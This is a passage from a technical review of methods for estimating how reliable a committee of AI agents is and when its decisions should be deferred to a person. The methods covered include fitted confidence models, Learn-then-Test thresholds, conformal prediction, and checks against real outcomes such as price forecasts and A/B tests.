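A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee a better committee. On MMLU, the logistic model could have acted on 66% of questions while staying at least 95% accurate, compared with 40% for vote share. The model that read all the responses could have acted on 91%, despite its lower AUROC, because its own answers were right more often than the majority's. (These figures choose the cut-off after seeing the outcomes, so an operator should expect somewhat less.)

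To test transfer, Jiang trained each model on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth. The logistic model's AUROC fell by 0.03 on StrategyQA and rose by 0.04 on ARC-Challenge, but its average stayed at 0.80. The neural network's average improved from 0.78 to 0.82, probably because it had more than 2,000 training questions instead of about 500. AUROC measures only ranking. The probabilities may transfer less well, because a model's intercept depends on how often the majority is right, which was 96% of the time on ARC-Challenge but less on the other benchmarks.

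On StrategyQA, Jiang also removed features one at a time. Removing the certainty of the majority's language lowered AUROC the most, by 0.023. Removing either the complexity of the reasoning or the vote share lowered it by 0.007. With vote share as its only feature, the logistic model scored 0.64, so the features were more useful together than any one was alone.

Evidence overlap is the closest of these features to evidence consistency, but its effect is not among the largest reported. In close votes on StrategyQA, the majority was right 60% of the time when overlap was high and the explanations diverged late, compared with 25% when overlap was low. The 25% figure comes from only eight questions, and even 60% is far too low to act on at a threshold of 0.90. The agents were also recalling facts, not citing documents, so overlap here does not measure whether separate sources support an answer.

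Mixing models gave some of the same benefit as using the reasoning features. When Jiang replaced two of the five Qwen agents with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of plain vote share on TruthfulQA rose from 0.80 to 0.88, above the 0.87 that the reasoning features had achieved with five Qwen agents. Adding those features to the mixed committee raised the AUROC by only another 0.02.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to test an estimator that combines vote disagreement, confidence spread, evidence consistency and mandate tension. DiscoUQ doesn't measure confidence spread, and its roles are ways of reasoning rather than duties that could conflict. The release formula therefore illustrates the arithmetic, and nobody has measured what its coefficients should be.

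### Using each agent's past record

The estimators described so far rely mostly on the agents' output in the current case. *Roundtable Policy* (2025) also uses their past performance. In its science test, nine models, including GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, answer questions from nine subject areas. Other models grade each answer from −100 to 100 and attach a margin of uncertainty. The method averages these grades into a table with one entry per model and subject. For a new question, a final model receives all the answers, along with the records of the models that wrote them, and writes a combined answer.

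The table compares its scores with those of majority voting and Mixture-of-Agents, in which layers of models read and combine one another's answers without using past records.

| Subject | Majority vote | Mixture-of-Agents | Roundtable Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 85.9 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| Geoscience | 79.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Biology | 50.9 | 53.5 | 47.6 |
| Average of all nine | 77.1 | 83.3 | 82.9 |

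Past records can't explain most of the gain over voting, since Mixture-of-Agents doesn't use them and does slightly better on average. The records may still help somewhat, because *Roundtable Policy* improved as more rounds of grading were added to its table.

Biology may have gone badly because the nine models' records there were too close to rank reliably. Their scores ranged only from 42 to 52, with margins of error of about 5 to 7 points, so most of the differences could have been noise. In mathematics, the scores ranged from 50 to 89, so the table clearly showed which models to trust.

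History is most useful when agents differ widely and consistently in accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that if agents err independently, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds of that agent's accuracy. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% agent can outvote five 60% agents. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that its own accuracy-based weights are optimal if the accuracies are known. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) adapts Cooke's method, an established way of weighting human experts, and finds that weighting matters more when the models differ more.

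A good record is also more useful than a current signal that doesn't discriminate, such as stated confidence that is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But if the same four agents approve two releases and the same fifth agent rejects both, their records give both releases the same *r*, and only signals from each case can distinguish them. Records also go out of date when a model or the kind of case changes.

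An agent's record is weak evidence when it covers only a few questions. *EMS* (2026) scores each agent on the past questions most similar to the current one and pulls the score towards one half when there are few of them. One way to do this is to add five imaginary successes and five imaginary failures to the record. An agent with three successes out of three then scores 0.62, and one with 90 out of 100 scores 0.86. However, *EMS* counts agreement with the committee's final answer as a success, so an agent's score falls when it is the only one to get a question right. A reliability estimate should use a record of correct answers instead.

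### Counting the same disagreement twice

Margin and spread partly measure the same thing. If all five agents state a confidence of 0.85, a unanimous vote has a spread of zero and a 4–1 vote has a spread of 0.28, only because one agent voted the other way. Most of the release's spread of 0.29 also comes from the split vote.

In the record of 100 releases, the committee was right on 58 of 60 unanimous decisions and 30 of 40 split ones. Suppose that every split was 4–1 and every agent always stated 0.85. The odds of being right are 29 to 1 for a unanimous vote and 3 to 1 for a split, so a split divides the odds by 9.7. If the operator fits one model to margin and another to spread, then adds both penalties, a split divides the odds by 9.7 twice. The estimate for split decisions falls to 24%, although the committee was right on 75% of them.

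Fitting both signals in one model avoids this error, but it can't show which signal is predictive. A model that used only margin and a model that used only spread would fit these data equally well, but their estimates would differ for a new 4–1 vote in which the dissenter stated a confidence of 0.55. The margin model would give 0.75, as for any other split, and the spread model would give 0.89.

One remedy is to replace the total spread with something the vote doesn't already determine, such as the dissenters' average confidence. Another is to discount the total. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) studied debates between two agents, where adding their log-odds as if they were independent can count shared evidence twice. A single discount learned from data reduced the resulting miscalibration. If two agents each state a confidence of 0.80, the combined estimate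 is 0.94 when they are treated as independent and 0.80 when the sum of their log-odds is halved.

A mandate term can count the same dissent twice. The security agent's rejection already lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.6, which reduces the log-odds by 1.2, and the mandate term then subtracts more. SCUR's three warnings also overlap somewhat because they all use the same estimate of the panel's preference.

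### Small samples

The precision of a fitted model is limited more by the number of mistakes in the data than by the number of cases. The 100 past releases include only 12 wrong decisions. Suppose 4 of them were among 50 releases with consistent evidence and 8 among 50 without it. The fitted coefficient for consistent evidence is 0.78, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.1, which is too wide to show whether consistency helps. With 1,000 releases in the same proportions, there would be 120 wrong decisions and the interval would be about 0.4 to 1.2.

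This matters most near the threshold. With fully consistent evidence, the release has an *r* of 0.89, and raising the evidence coefficient from 2 to 2.1 would be enough to ship it.

Having few mistakes to learn from hurts flexible models more. DiscoUQ's neural network had few on ARC-Challenge and ranked answers worse than plain vote share did, which Jiang attributes to overfitting. The paper reports AUROCs of both 0.73 and 0.70 for the network when trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, which suggests how much the result can vary between runs. The network's AUROC rose to 0.84 when it was trained on the other three benchmarks.

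A learned model can be worthwhile when there are plenty of labelled cases. One example is CAGE-Cal, which also uses the network of communication between agents. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) learns from patterns of agreement among several models, and its probabilities are better calibrated than the models' own confidences. Wang and colleagues look up the most similar past debates instead of using coefficients, but this also needs enough past cases.

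An operator with only a dozen recorded mistakes should probably start with a logistic model that uses one or two signals, shrink its coefficients towards zero, and retain blocking rules for missing evidence and unresolved mandates. The operator should then add a signal only if it improves results on cases left out of the fitting. Plausible signals can fail such a test. In experiments by Lin and colleagues with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

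### Missing responses

Agents time out, return text that a program can't read or omit their confidence. The usual practice is to drop them. Mishra and colleagues, for example, count only valid responses when their panel of models labels documents. On a panel of three models with weights of 6, 3 and 2, losing the first model's response means that the second model's answer wins whenever the remaining two disagree.

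In the release committee, dropping a response could reverse the decision. Suppose the evidence score is 0.5 and the security agent times out. The remaining four agents are unanimous, so the margin rises to 1.0, the spread falls to 0.06, and *r* rises from 0.76 to 0.96. The committee would ship the release because its only objector did not answer. Timeouts may not be random, since an agent that has found a complicated problem may need more time to investigate it.

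A safer method is to calculate *r* twice, once without the missing agent and once as if it had voted against the decision with its usual confidence. If both values are on the same side of the threshold, the missing response doesn't matter. Here they are 0.96 and 0.76, on opposite sides of 0.90, so the operator should run the agent again or defer. If the missing agent is the only one with a particular mandate, the committee should wait for it whatever the two values are.

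A whole signal can also be missing. Two of SCUR's five benchmarks had no data on swapped answers or changed instructions, so Ba and colleagues left out that warning and averaged the other two in the same way. This treats the missing warning as if it equaled the average of the other two, which is reasonable for ranking cases that all lack the same signal. In a committee where only some cases lack evidence scores, it would let a decision with no recorded evidence pass because of its votes.

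## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

If a model was fitted to data with only 12 mistakes, decisions it gives an *r* of 0.93 may be right much less than 93% of the time. The operator can treat *r* as a score rather than a probability, choose a cut-off, and use past cases to set an upper limit on the selective risk above that cut-off, with a stated confidence such as 95%.

The score must put cases in the right order for a cut-off to work, but it doesn't have to be a probability. If the operator halved every score and the cut-off, the committee would act on the same cases. A SCUR score or the hand-weighted sum could therefore be used without conversion. The score must be calibrated when the threshold comes from the cost rule, because 0.90 in that rule means a 90% chance of being right.

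No cut-off can correct a score that ranks less reliable votes above more reliable ones. In the committee whose five agents sometimes copied one judgement, 4–1 votes were more reliable than 5–0 votes. Any cut-off on the vote margin that accepted the 4–1 votes would also accept the 5–0 votes.

### How many past cases a guarantee needs

In the earlier table of ten cases, a threshold of 0.90 led to four actions, one of them wrong. Four actions are too few to tell whether the threshold is good or very bad. If the true selective risk were 10%, at least one of the four would be wrong 34% of the time. If it were 50%, at most one would be wrong 31% of the time.

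Suppose the committee acts on *n* calibration cases and gets them all right. If the selective risk were α, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − α)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the risk is at most α, the operator needs this probability to be 0.05 or less, which means

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 10% this gives 29 cases, and for a limit of 1% it gives 299. Each mistake in the record raises the requirement:

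| Limit on selective risk | No mistakes | One mistake | Two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only cases above the threshold count toward the required sample. A committee with 40% coverage needs about 73 labelled cases to get 29 that it would act on, and about 750 to get 299.

The release committee was right on 58 of its 60 unanimous decisions, an error rate of 3.3%. With two mistakes, it would need 61 cases to establish with 95% confidence that the risk of error is at most 10%, so it is one case short.

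### Learn-then-Test

These figures apply to one threshold that the operator chose without looking at the calibration cases. Most operators will want to compare several thresholds and keep the one that lets the committee act most often, but each one they test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. If ten thresholds all exceeded the risk limit and each was tested at the 5% level on separate data, at least one would pass about 40% of the time.

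Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a procedure that allows for this. For a committee, it works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration cases.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration cases on which the committee would act and the mistakes among them.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing that few mistakes, or fewer, if the selective risk were exactly at the limit. This is the threshold's *p*-value.
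4. Keep the thresholds whose *p*-values are low enough after a correction for the number tried.
5. Use any threshold that remains, normally the one with the highest coverage.

With 95% confidence, every threshold that remains has a selective risk within the limit. If none remains, the committee defers every case.

The table shows an invented example with 200 calibration cases and a risk limit of 10%.

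| Threshold | Cases acted on | Mistakes | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 2 | 0.024 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 5 | 0.058 |
| 0.80 | 130 | 7 | 0.046 |

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% by the number of thresholds. A threshold then passes only if its *p*-value is at most 0.0125, and none of the four does.

Fixed-sequence testing does better here. The operator orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the committee uses 0.90 and acts on 35% of cases. It can't use 0.80, even though that *p*-value is below 0.05, because testing stopped at 0.85. No further correction is needed, because the procedure can only go wrong if it passes the first threshold in the sequence that truly breaks the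 limit, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, this approach certified settings much more readily than Bonferroni's.

A threshold can also be a combination of settings, such as the blocking rule's limits on margin, spread and evidence. Ten values for each limit would give 1,000 combinations. Even with Bonferroni's correction, a combination that made no mistakes would need only 94 acted-on cases to certify a 10% risk, compared with 29 for a single combination chosen in advance. Chatrath and colleagues avoid the correction by choosing an oversight policy on one set of cases and testing only that policy, unchanged, on another set.

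### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In this literature, *coverage* means how often the set contains the right answer. This section calls that *set coverage* to distinguish it from the share of cases on which the committee acts.

The common version, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

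1. For each of *n* calibration cases, take the committee's probability for the answer that proved correct and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the committee gave the correct answer little support.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
3. For a new case, keep every answer with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

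The set then contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. By symmetry, if the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all *n* + 1 scores, so the probability that it is no higher than *q* is at least 1 − α, however badly calibrated the agents are.

For example, with 19 past releases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.70, the committee keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. For the current release, the average probabilities were 0.68 that approval is right and 0.32 that rejection is, so both options stay in the set and the committee defers. If the security agent puts the chance of a failure at 0.15, the probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17, so only approval remains and the committee acts.

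Nineteen cases are fewer than the 29 that the binomial test requires, but they give a weaker guarantee. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 19 cases, about 42% of calibration sets give a true set coverage below 90%. With Learn-then-Test, at most 5% of calibration sets lead to an excessive risk.

*Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) applies conformal methods to claims in answers that several models produce together. About 60% of random splits of the data met the 90% target, as expected from a guarantee that holds only on average.

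Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, applies the idea to a whole system and gives it one number, the "reliability level". The system answers each question several times, and a person checks its most frequent answer on 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number of questions checked. It was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on school mathematics and 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU.

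By this formula, the release committee's 88 correct decisions out of 100 give 87.1%. Like average accuracy, this figure can help an operator choose between committees but not between cases. It can also be too high for a particular batch. For example, 50 correct answers out of 50 give 98.0%, while the binomial test supports only 94.2% with 95% confidence.

### Acting only on single-answer sets

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies split conformal prediction to a committee. In its method, Conformal Social Choice, three agents (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds. In each round, every agent reports a probability for every option. The method averages these probabilities with equal weights (a linear opinion pool) and uses the average to build a set of answer options.

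If the set contains one answer, the committee acts on it. If it contains several, the committee passes them to a person as a shortlist, because the guarantee applies to the whole set and doesn't justify picking one answer from it. If the set is empty, the case goes to full manual review.

The researchers tested this on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options. They aimed for 95% set coverage and calibrated on half of each subject's questions. The committee acted in the first round that produced a single-answer set. The last two columns compare its accuracy with that of a committee that stops as soon as all the agents agree. Both columns exclude cases that first met the stopping rule in the final round.

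| Subject | Set coverage, final round | Share acted on | Accuracy, single-answer sets | Accuracy, unanimous agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.5% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Physics | 94.2% | 87.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Chemistry | 95.6% | 78.8% | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| Economics | 93.6% | 73.9% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Psychology | 93.5% | 54.1% | 94.7% | 83.7% |
| Engineering | 95.0% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
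| Health | 95.6% | 34.2% | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| Law | 96.4% | 6.2% | 90.0% | 67.9% |

Set coverage stayed close to the target, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the accuracy of the single-answer sets, which was between 90.0% and 96.8%. In Law, only 6.2% of sets contain one answer. If the guarantee allows 5% of all sets to miss the right answer, up to 81% of these single-answer sets could be wrong without breaking it. The 90.0% for Law is based on only 30 answers, 27 of them correct, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is about 24%.

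Stopping early also breaks the guarantee. The guarantee holds for any one round chosen in advance, but the committee acts on the first round that produces a single answer, so a wrong answer has four chances to appear alone. Calibrating each round so that its set omits the correct answer at most 1.25% of the time would restore the 95% guarantee, but the sets would be larger and the committee would defer more often.

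At the end of the debates, all the agents agreed on a wrong answer in 586 of 4,158 cases. The final-round conformal set contained more than one answer in 81.9% of these cases, and in 31.9% of those where the agents agreed on the right answer. A threshold of 0.95 on the leading answer's average probability deferred 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones, so the conformal method is not clearly better at choosing which cases to defer. It does add a guarantee on set coverage and a shortlist for the reviewer.

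The method catches few errors when the committee's accuracy is already close to the target. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong agreements, because acting on almost every answer kept set coverage near 95%.

### A lower bound from similar debates

The budgeted act-or-defer method of Wang and colleagues, which uses the same three models, tries to certify individual debates more directly. It takes the two numbers that summarize a debate, the leading answer's probability and its lead, and finds the *k* past debates with the most similar values. If *q̂* is the share of those debates in which the leading answer was right, the lower bound on reliability is

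*L* = *q̂* − *b* − √(ln(*TM* / δ) / (2*k*))

The term *b* allows for past debates that are similar to the new one but not identical. The square root allows for luck in a sample of *k* debates. *T* is the number of rounds, *M* is the number of values of *k* that the method tries, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of the bounds is too high. With four rounds, three values of *k* (128, 256 and 512) and δ = 0.03, the allowance for luck is 0.153 for the smallest group and 0.077 for the largest. In each round, the method takes the highest of the three bounds, and it acts in the first round where that bound reaches the threshold. Since δ covers every round, the guarantee still holds when the method stops early.

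For example, if the leading answer was right in 500 of the 512 nearest debates and *b* is 0.02, the bound is 0.977 − 0.02 − 0.077 = 0.88. Even a perfect record with *b* = 0 would give a bound of only 0.923, so a committee with these settings could never act at a threshold of 0.95. A bound of 0.99 would require about 30,000 similar debates without a mistake.

The operator sets a budget for the wrong-action rate, which is the share of all cases, including deferred ones, in which the committee acts wrongly. The method subtracts 0.03 from this budget for δ and 0.02 for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. The threshold is one minus the remainder. A budget of 0.33 leaves 0.28, so the committee acts when the lower bound is at least 0.72.

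The guarantee holds only if *b* and the 0.02 are large enough, and the method cannot prove that they are. Two debates can have the same leading probability and lead even if the agents relied on separate facts in one and copied a single claim in the other. The researchers checked *b* by doubling it, which reduced the share of cases acted on by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Error rate if always acting after the final round | Budget | Share acted on | Accuracy when acting | Wrong-action rate |
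|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |

Every budget is larger than the error rate the committee would have had by acting on all its final answers, so the guarantee is weaker than what the committee could achieve without deferring anything. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the method used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the four largest benchmarks. This mainly shows that their choice of budgets carried over to new cases, because they had chosen the budgets on training data so that wrong actions would use at most 10%. They describe the budgets for GPQA and MuSR as a sign of insufficient data rather than a safe setting.

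Accuracy improves on the selected cases, but simpler rules can match it. On the four largest benchmarks, Wang and colleagues tuned a plain threshold on the leading probability to act as often as the method, and its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the method's. A trained classifier did between 0.3 points worse and 1.6 points better than the method. The method's advantage is turning a stated budget into a threshold before deployment, although its bounds are too loose for strict budgets without many more past cases.

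### Lowering the score when agents dispute the facts

A better confidence score can make a strict limit on errors more practical. *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) lowers a committee's confidence as factual disagreement between its agents rises. It then uses Learn-then-Test to choose a threshold that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among accepted claims.

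For illustration, a simple penalty could subtract the standard deviation of the agents' scores from their average. If three agents each score a claim at 0.90, the average stays at 0.90. If they score a second claim at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7, the average is the same, but the penalty reduces it to 0.76. A threshold of 0.80 would then accept the first claim and defer the second.

With a risk limit of 2%, Kostka and Chudziak's method accepted 71.7% of the claims worth accepting, compared with 47.4% for simpler baselines. Because the limit is the same, the gain suggests that the penalty ranks claims better. Like any measure of disagreement, the penalty can't detect an error when all the agents make the same mistake.

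### Certifying unanimous votes

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) addresses that problem with a method called ProbeGuard. The paper tests it on a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers to each question from one small model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers disagree, the system retrieves medical documents and asks again, for up to eight rounds, and stops once all eight answers agree.

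On MedQA, all eight samples agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. Unanimous first-round answers were wrong 17.7% of the time on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, 22.3% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. Panels that combine different models may do better.

How the samples reach agreement gives some indication of whether their answer is right. On MedQA, the error rate rose to 58.2% on questions where the samples reached agreement in the fourth round. A score was built from how the votes changed, how long minority answers survived, what the searches returned and how the explanations related to one another. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.512 for final agreement.

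Final agreement is a weak baseline, however, because the system normally stops only when all agents agree. The entropy of the first-round votes alone reached 0.681 on MedQA and nearly matched the full score on MMLU-Pro (0.703 against 0.704). Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the first-round votes.

When the first vote is unanimous, there is no path to examine. ProbeGuard instead checks whether the conclusions of the eight explanations support one another, then looks for evidence against the answer:

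1. The model writes search queries that could support other answers or contradict the agreed one.
2. The system retrieves documents with those queries.
3. All eight samples answer again with the documents in view and an instruction to act as devil's advocates.
4. ProbeGuard records the share that keep the original answer.

Across the three main benchmarks, the majority abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Control tests on MedQA suggest that the retrieved evidence caused most of these changes. The devil's-advocate instruction alone changed none of the 746 majority answers, and irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong ones.

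Still, nearly three-quarters or more of the wrong answers survived the probe, so survival is only modest evidence that an answer is right. On MedQA, the share of samples that kept the answer had an AUROC of 0.642 among unanimous votes, and adding the check on explanations raised it to 0.685. The probe took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for generating the original answers.

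ProbeGuard then applies Learn-then-Test separately to questions with immediate agreement and to those with later agreement. It always defers questions on which the samples never agree. With a risk limit of 15%, it acted on 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA votes, or about 32% of all MedQA questions. The observed error rate among those votes was 9.0%.

The 15% limit is less demanding than it looks, since only 13.4% of all the unanimous votes were wrong. With enough calibration cases, the system could have certified the whole group without any probe. With a larger calibration set of 875 unanimous votes, ProbeGuard acted on 89.2% of the test votes under the same limit. To meet a 10% limit, it has to find a group with a lower error rate than average. It acted on only 21.9% of the test votes under that limit, with an observed error rate of 6.5%.

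The fall from 13.4% to 9.0% in the original test is better evidence that the checks help. It also implies that about 19% of the votes deferred to a clinician were wrong.

### Averages, changed cases and weak signals

A limit on selective risk applies to the acted-on cases as a group. Suppose 90% of them are routine releases with an error rate of 7% and 10% are database migrations with an error rate of 37%. The overall risk is 10%, but that average does not justify shipping the migrations. Certifying migrations separately requires at least 29 acted-on migrations, which would take about 290 acted-on cases in total to collect.

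For the same reason, a risk limit can't replace the cost rule. Acting on all 100 past releases would have met a limit of 15%, but if the cost rule sets a threshold of 0.85, the committee should still defer its split decisions, because only 75% of them were right.

The guarantees also assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. A new model, a changed prompt, a different mix of releases or ordinary changes in real cases over time can break this assumption. Combining data from similar sources doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and Yang could not certify any threshold when they pooled the unanimous votes from MedQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro, because the two groups had different error rates. The binomial test also requires independent cases. Twenty-nine releases that all passed the same faulty test suite provide much less evidence than 29 independent successes.

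A weak signal can satisfy a guarantee, but only by deferring often. Suppose a score is unrelated to correctness and the committee is wrong 12% of the time. Every threshold has a selective risk of 12%, so no amount of calibration data will certify a limit of 10%, except by luck. The committee has to defer every question, which meets the limit but makes the committee useless. Conformal Social Choice deferred 93.8% of Law questions, and its final-round sets averaged 6.9 of the ten options, so the shortlists saved reviewers little work.

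## Tests against real outcomes

Fitted estimators and certified thresholds both need past cases with known answers. In most of the experiments so far, those answers came from exam answer keys. A release committee has no answer key, so someone has to wait thirty days, see whether the release failed and compare the result with the votes. Four studies have made similar comparisons, using asset prices, website experiments, settled prediction markets and investors' reactions to company announcements.

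### Disagreement and difficulty

*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) studied a council of AI investment advisers on iPulse AI, a commercial research platform developed by a company that Ramdowar founded. Ten configurations of Google's Gemini models represented seven investment approaches, such as looking for weak balance sheets or following economic cycles. In four batches between April and July 2026, they forecast how far the prices of 232 assets, mostly shares, would move over about three months. This produced 928 forecasts with known outcomes. The council's forecast is the average of the seven approaches' forecasts, and its disagreement is their standard deviation.

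Ramdowar sorted each batch into four equal groups by disagreement. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for the council and for a forecast of no price changes.

| Disagreement | Council's error | No-change error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | +0.41 |
| Second | 13.14 | 13.09 | +0.05 |
| Third | 16.10 | 15.81 | +0.29 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | −0.10 |

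The council's error doubled from the lowest quarter of disagreement to the highest, but the error of the no-change forecast rose just as much. The no-change forecast ignores the advisers, so its error depends only on how far the price moved. The advisers therefore disagreed most about assets whose prices went on to move a long way, and almost any forecast does badly on those. Disagreement tracked how hard an asset was to forecast and gave no clear sign of where the council had skill.

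Most of that difficulty was visible in advance from the asset's recent volatility, which had a rank correlation with disagreement of between 0.56 and 0.69 in each batch. Keeping only the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement cut the average error from 15.15 to 10.31 points. Keeping the quarter with the lowest volatility cut it to 7.97, and volatility can be calculated without any agents. Without the earliest batch, however, the two rules did equally well. Dividing disagreement by volatility didn't produce a better signal. The quarter with the lowest ratio had an average error of 18.45, worse than the overall average, because a very volatile asset can get a low ratio even when the advisers differ widely.

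The study had little room to detect skill because the council's median forecast was a move of only 3.16 points. The errors of two forecasts can't differ by more than the forecasts themselves do, so a council that predicts almost no change will have almost the same error as a forecast of no change.

The release committee's record could hide the same problem. Suppose its 100 past decisions divide by the size of the software change as follows:

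| | Unanimous | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 54 of 54 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Large changes | 4 of 6 right | 20 of 30 right |
| All releases | 58 of 60 right | 30 of 40 right |

Once the operator knows the size of a change, knowing whether the vote was unanimous doesn't help predict whether the committee is right. Unanimous or not, the committee is always right about small changes and right two-thirds of the time about large ones. Accepting its decision on every small change would cover 64 releases without a mistake, while accepting every unanimous decision would cover 60 with two mistakes.

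Disagreement can still help to estimate *r* in such a case, because difficulty makes mistakes more likely and the operator may have no better measure of difficulty. The confusion matters more for deferral, which is worthwhile only if the reviewer would do sufficiently better on the same case. If a hard case lowers the reviewer's accuracy as much as the committee's, disagreement is no reason to defer it. In Ramdowar's data, handing the most disputed quarter of forecasts to the no-change rule would have raised their average error slightly, from 21.05 to 21.15.

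Studies of text labelling also link disagreement to difficulty. In the more reliable datasets of *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models had an average agreement with a human coder of about 0.89 on clear texts, but 0.66 on texts on which other coders had disagreed. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances, and their majority label was less accurate when they disagreed more. Neither result shows whether disagreement provides information beyond how difficult a text is.

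*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted how many different sequences of steps an agent took when it repeated a task. After an adjustment for task difficulty, more variation was still associated with lower accuracy for Gemini (partial correlation −0.49), GPT-5 (−0.16) and Llama (−0.16), but not for Claude (0.01). Difficulty probably does not fully explain this association, although it was measured by the same four models' average success and so was not independent of the results.

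The value of agreement can also depend on how the committee combines its votes. In 436 of Ramdowar's cases, at least six of the seven approaches predicted the same direction. The average forecast had the right direction in 53.2% of these cases and in 44.1% of the others. When Ramdowar used the most common direction instead, accuracy in the other cases rose to 54.3% and the advantage of agreement disappeared. The two rules can conflict when a minority makes larger forecasts. If four approaches predict a rise of 1% and three predict a fall of 5%, the most common direction is up, but the average forecast is a fall of 1.6%. An operator should therefore use the committee's own decision rule when testing whether agreement predicts accuracy.

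### Repeatability and validity

An A/B test randomly shows each visitor either the existing web page (A) or a changed version (B) and records which one leads more of them to buy or sign up. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could pick the winner from screenshots. The model voted 16 to 20 times on each test, with the screenshots in varying order. The paper is about a product of Dooskin's own company, Squoosh.

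On 330 tests, the majority vote was only slightly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.14 against the real winners. Unanimous votes did better, with a kappa of 0.35 on the tests used for calibration. Dooskin then decided in advance to act only on unanimous votes and applied this rule to 109 tests that no calibration run had used. An earlier experiment had scored about 103 of these tests once with a different setup, so they were not entirely new.

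The panel was unanimous on 33 of the 109:

| | B won | A won |
|---|---|---|
| Panel chose B | 25 | 2 |
| Panel chose A | 6 | 0 |

The panel was right on 25 of 33 tests, or 75.8%. Always choosing B, the changed page, would have been right on 31, or 93.9%, because the collection consists mostly of tests that B won. The panel chose A six times and was wrong each time, and it chose B in both tests that A won. Its kappa was −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

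Dooskin nevertheless calls the result inconclusive. The test needed about 140 unanimous calls for an 80% chance of detecting a true kappa of 0.30, but Dooskin expected only 33. The plan therefore specified in advance that the result could neither confirm nor refute the rule.

The 95% interval for kappa, −0.20 to 0.00, is not strong evidence against the panel, even though it excludes positive values. Dooskin calculated it by resampling the same 33 cases. A won only two of them, and the panel chose A in neither, so kappa could not be positive in any resample.

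The panel was also almost perfectly repeatable. An earlier run, with a different number of votes and a different description of the context, picked the same page in all 31 tests that the two runs shared. The result therefore did not depend on luck in sampling the model's answers, but a mistaken preference for some kind of page would also recur in every run. In one mistake, all 36 votes from two runs went to an interactive sign-up process, but the plain sign-up page won.

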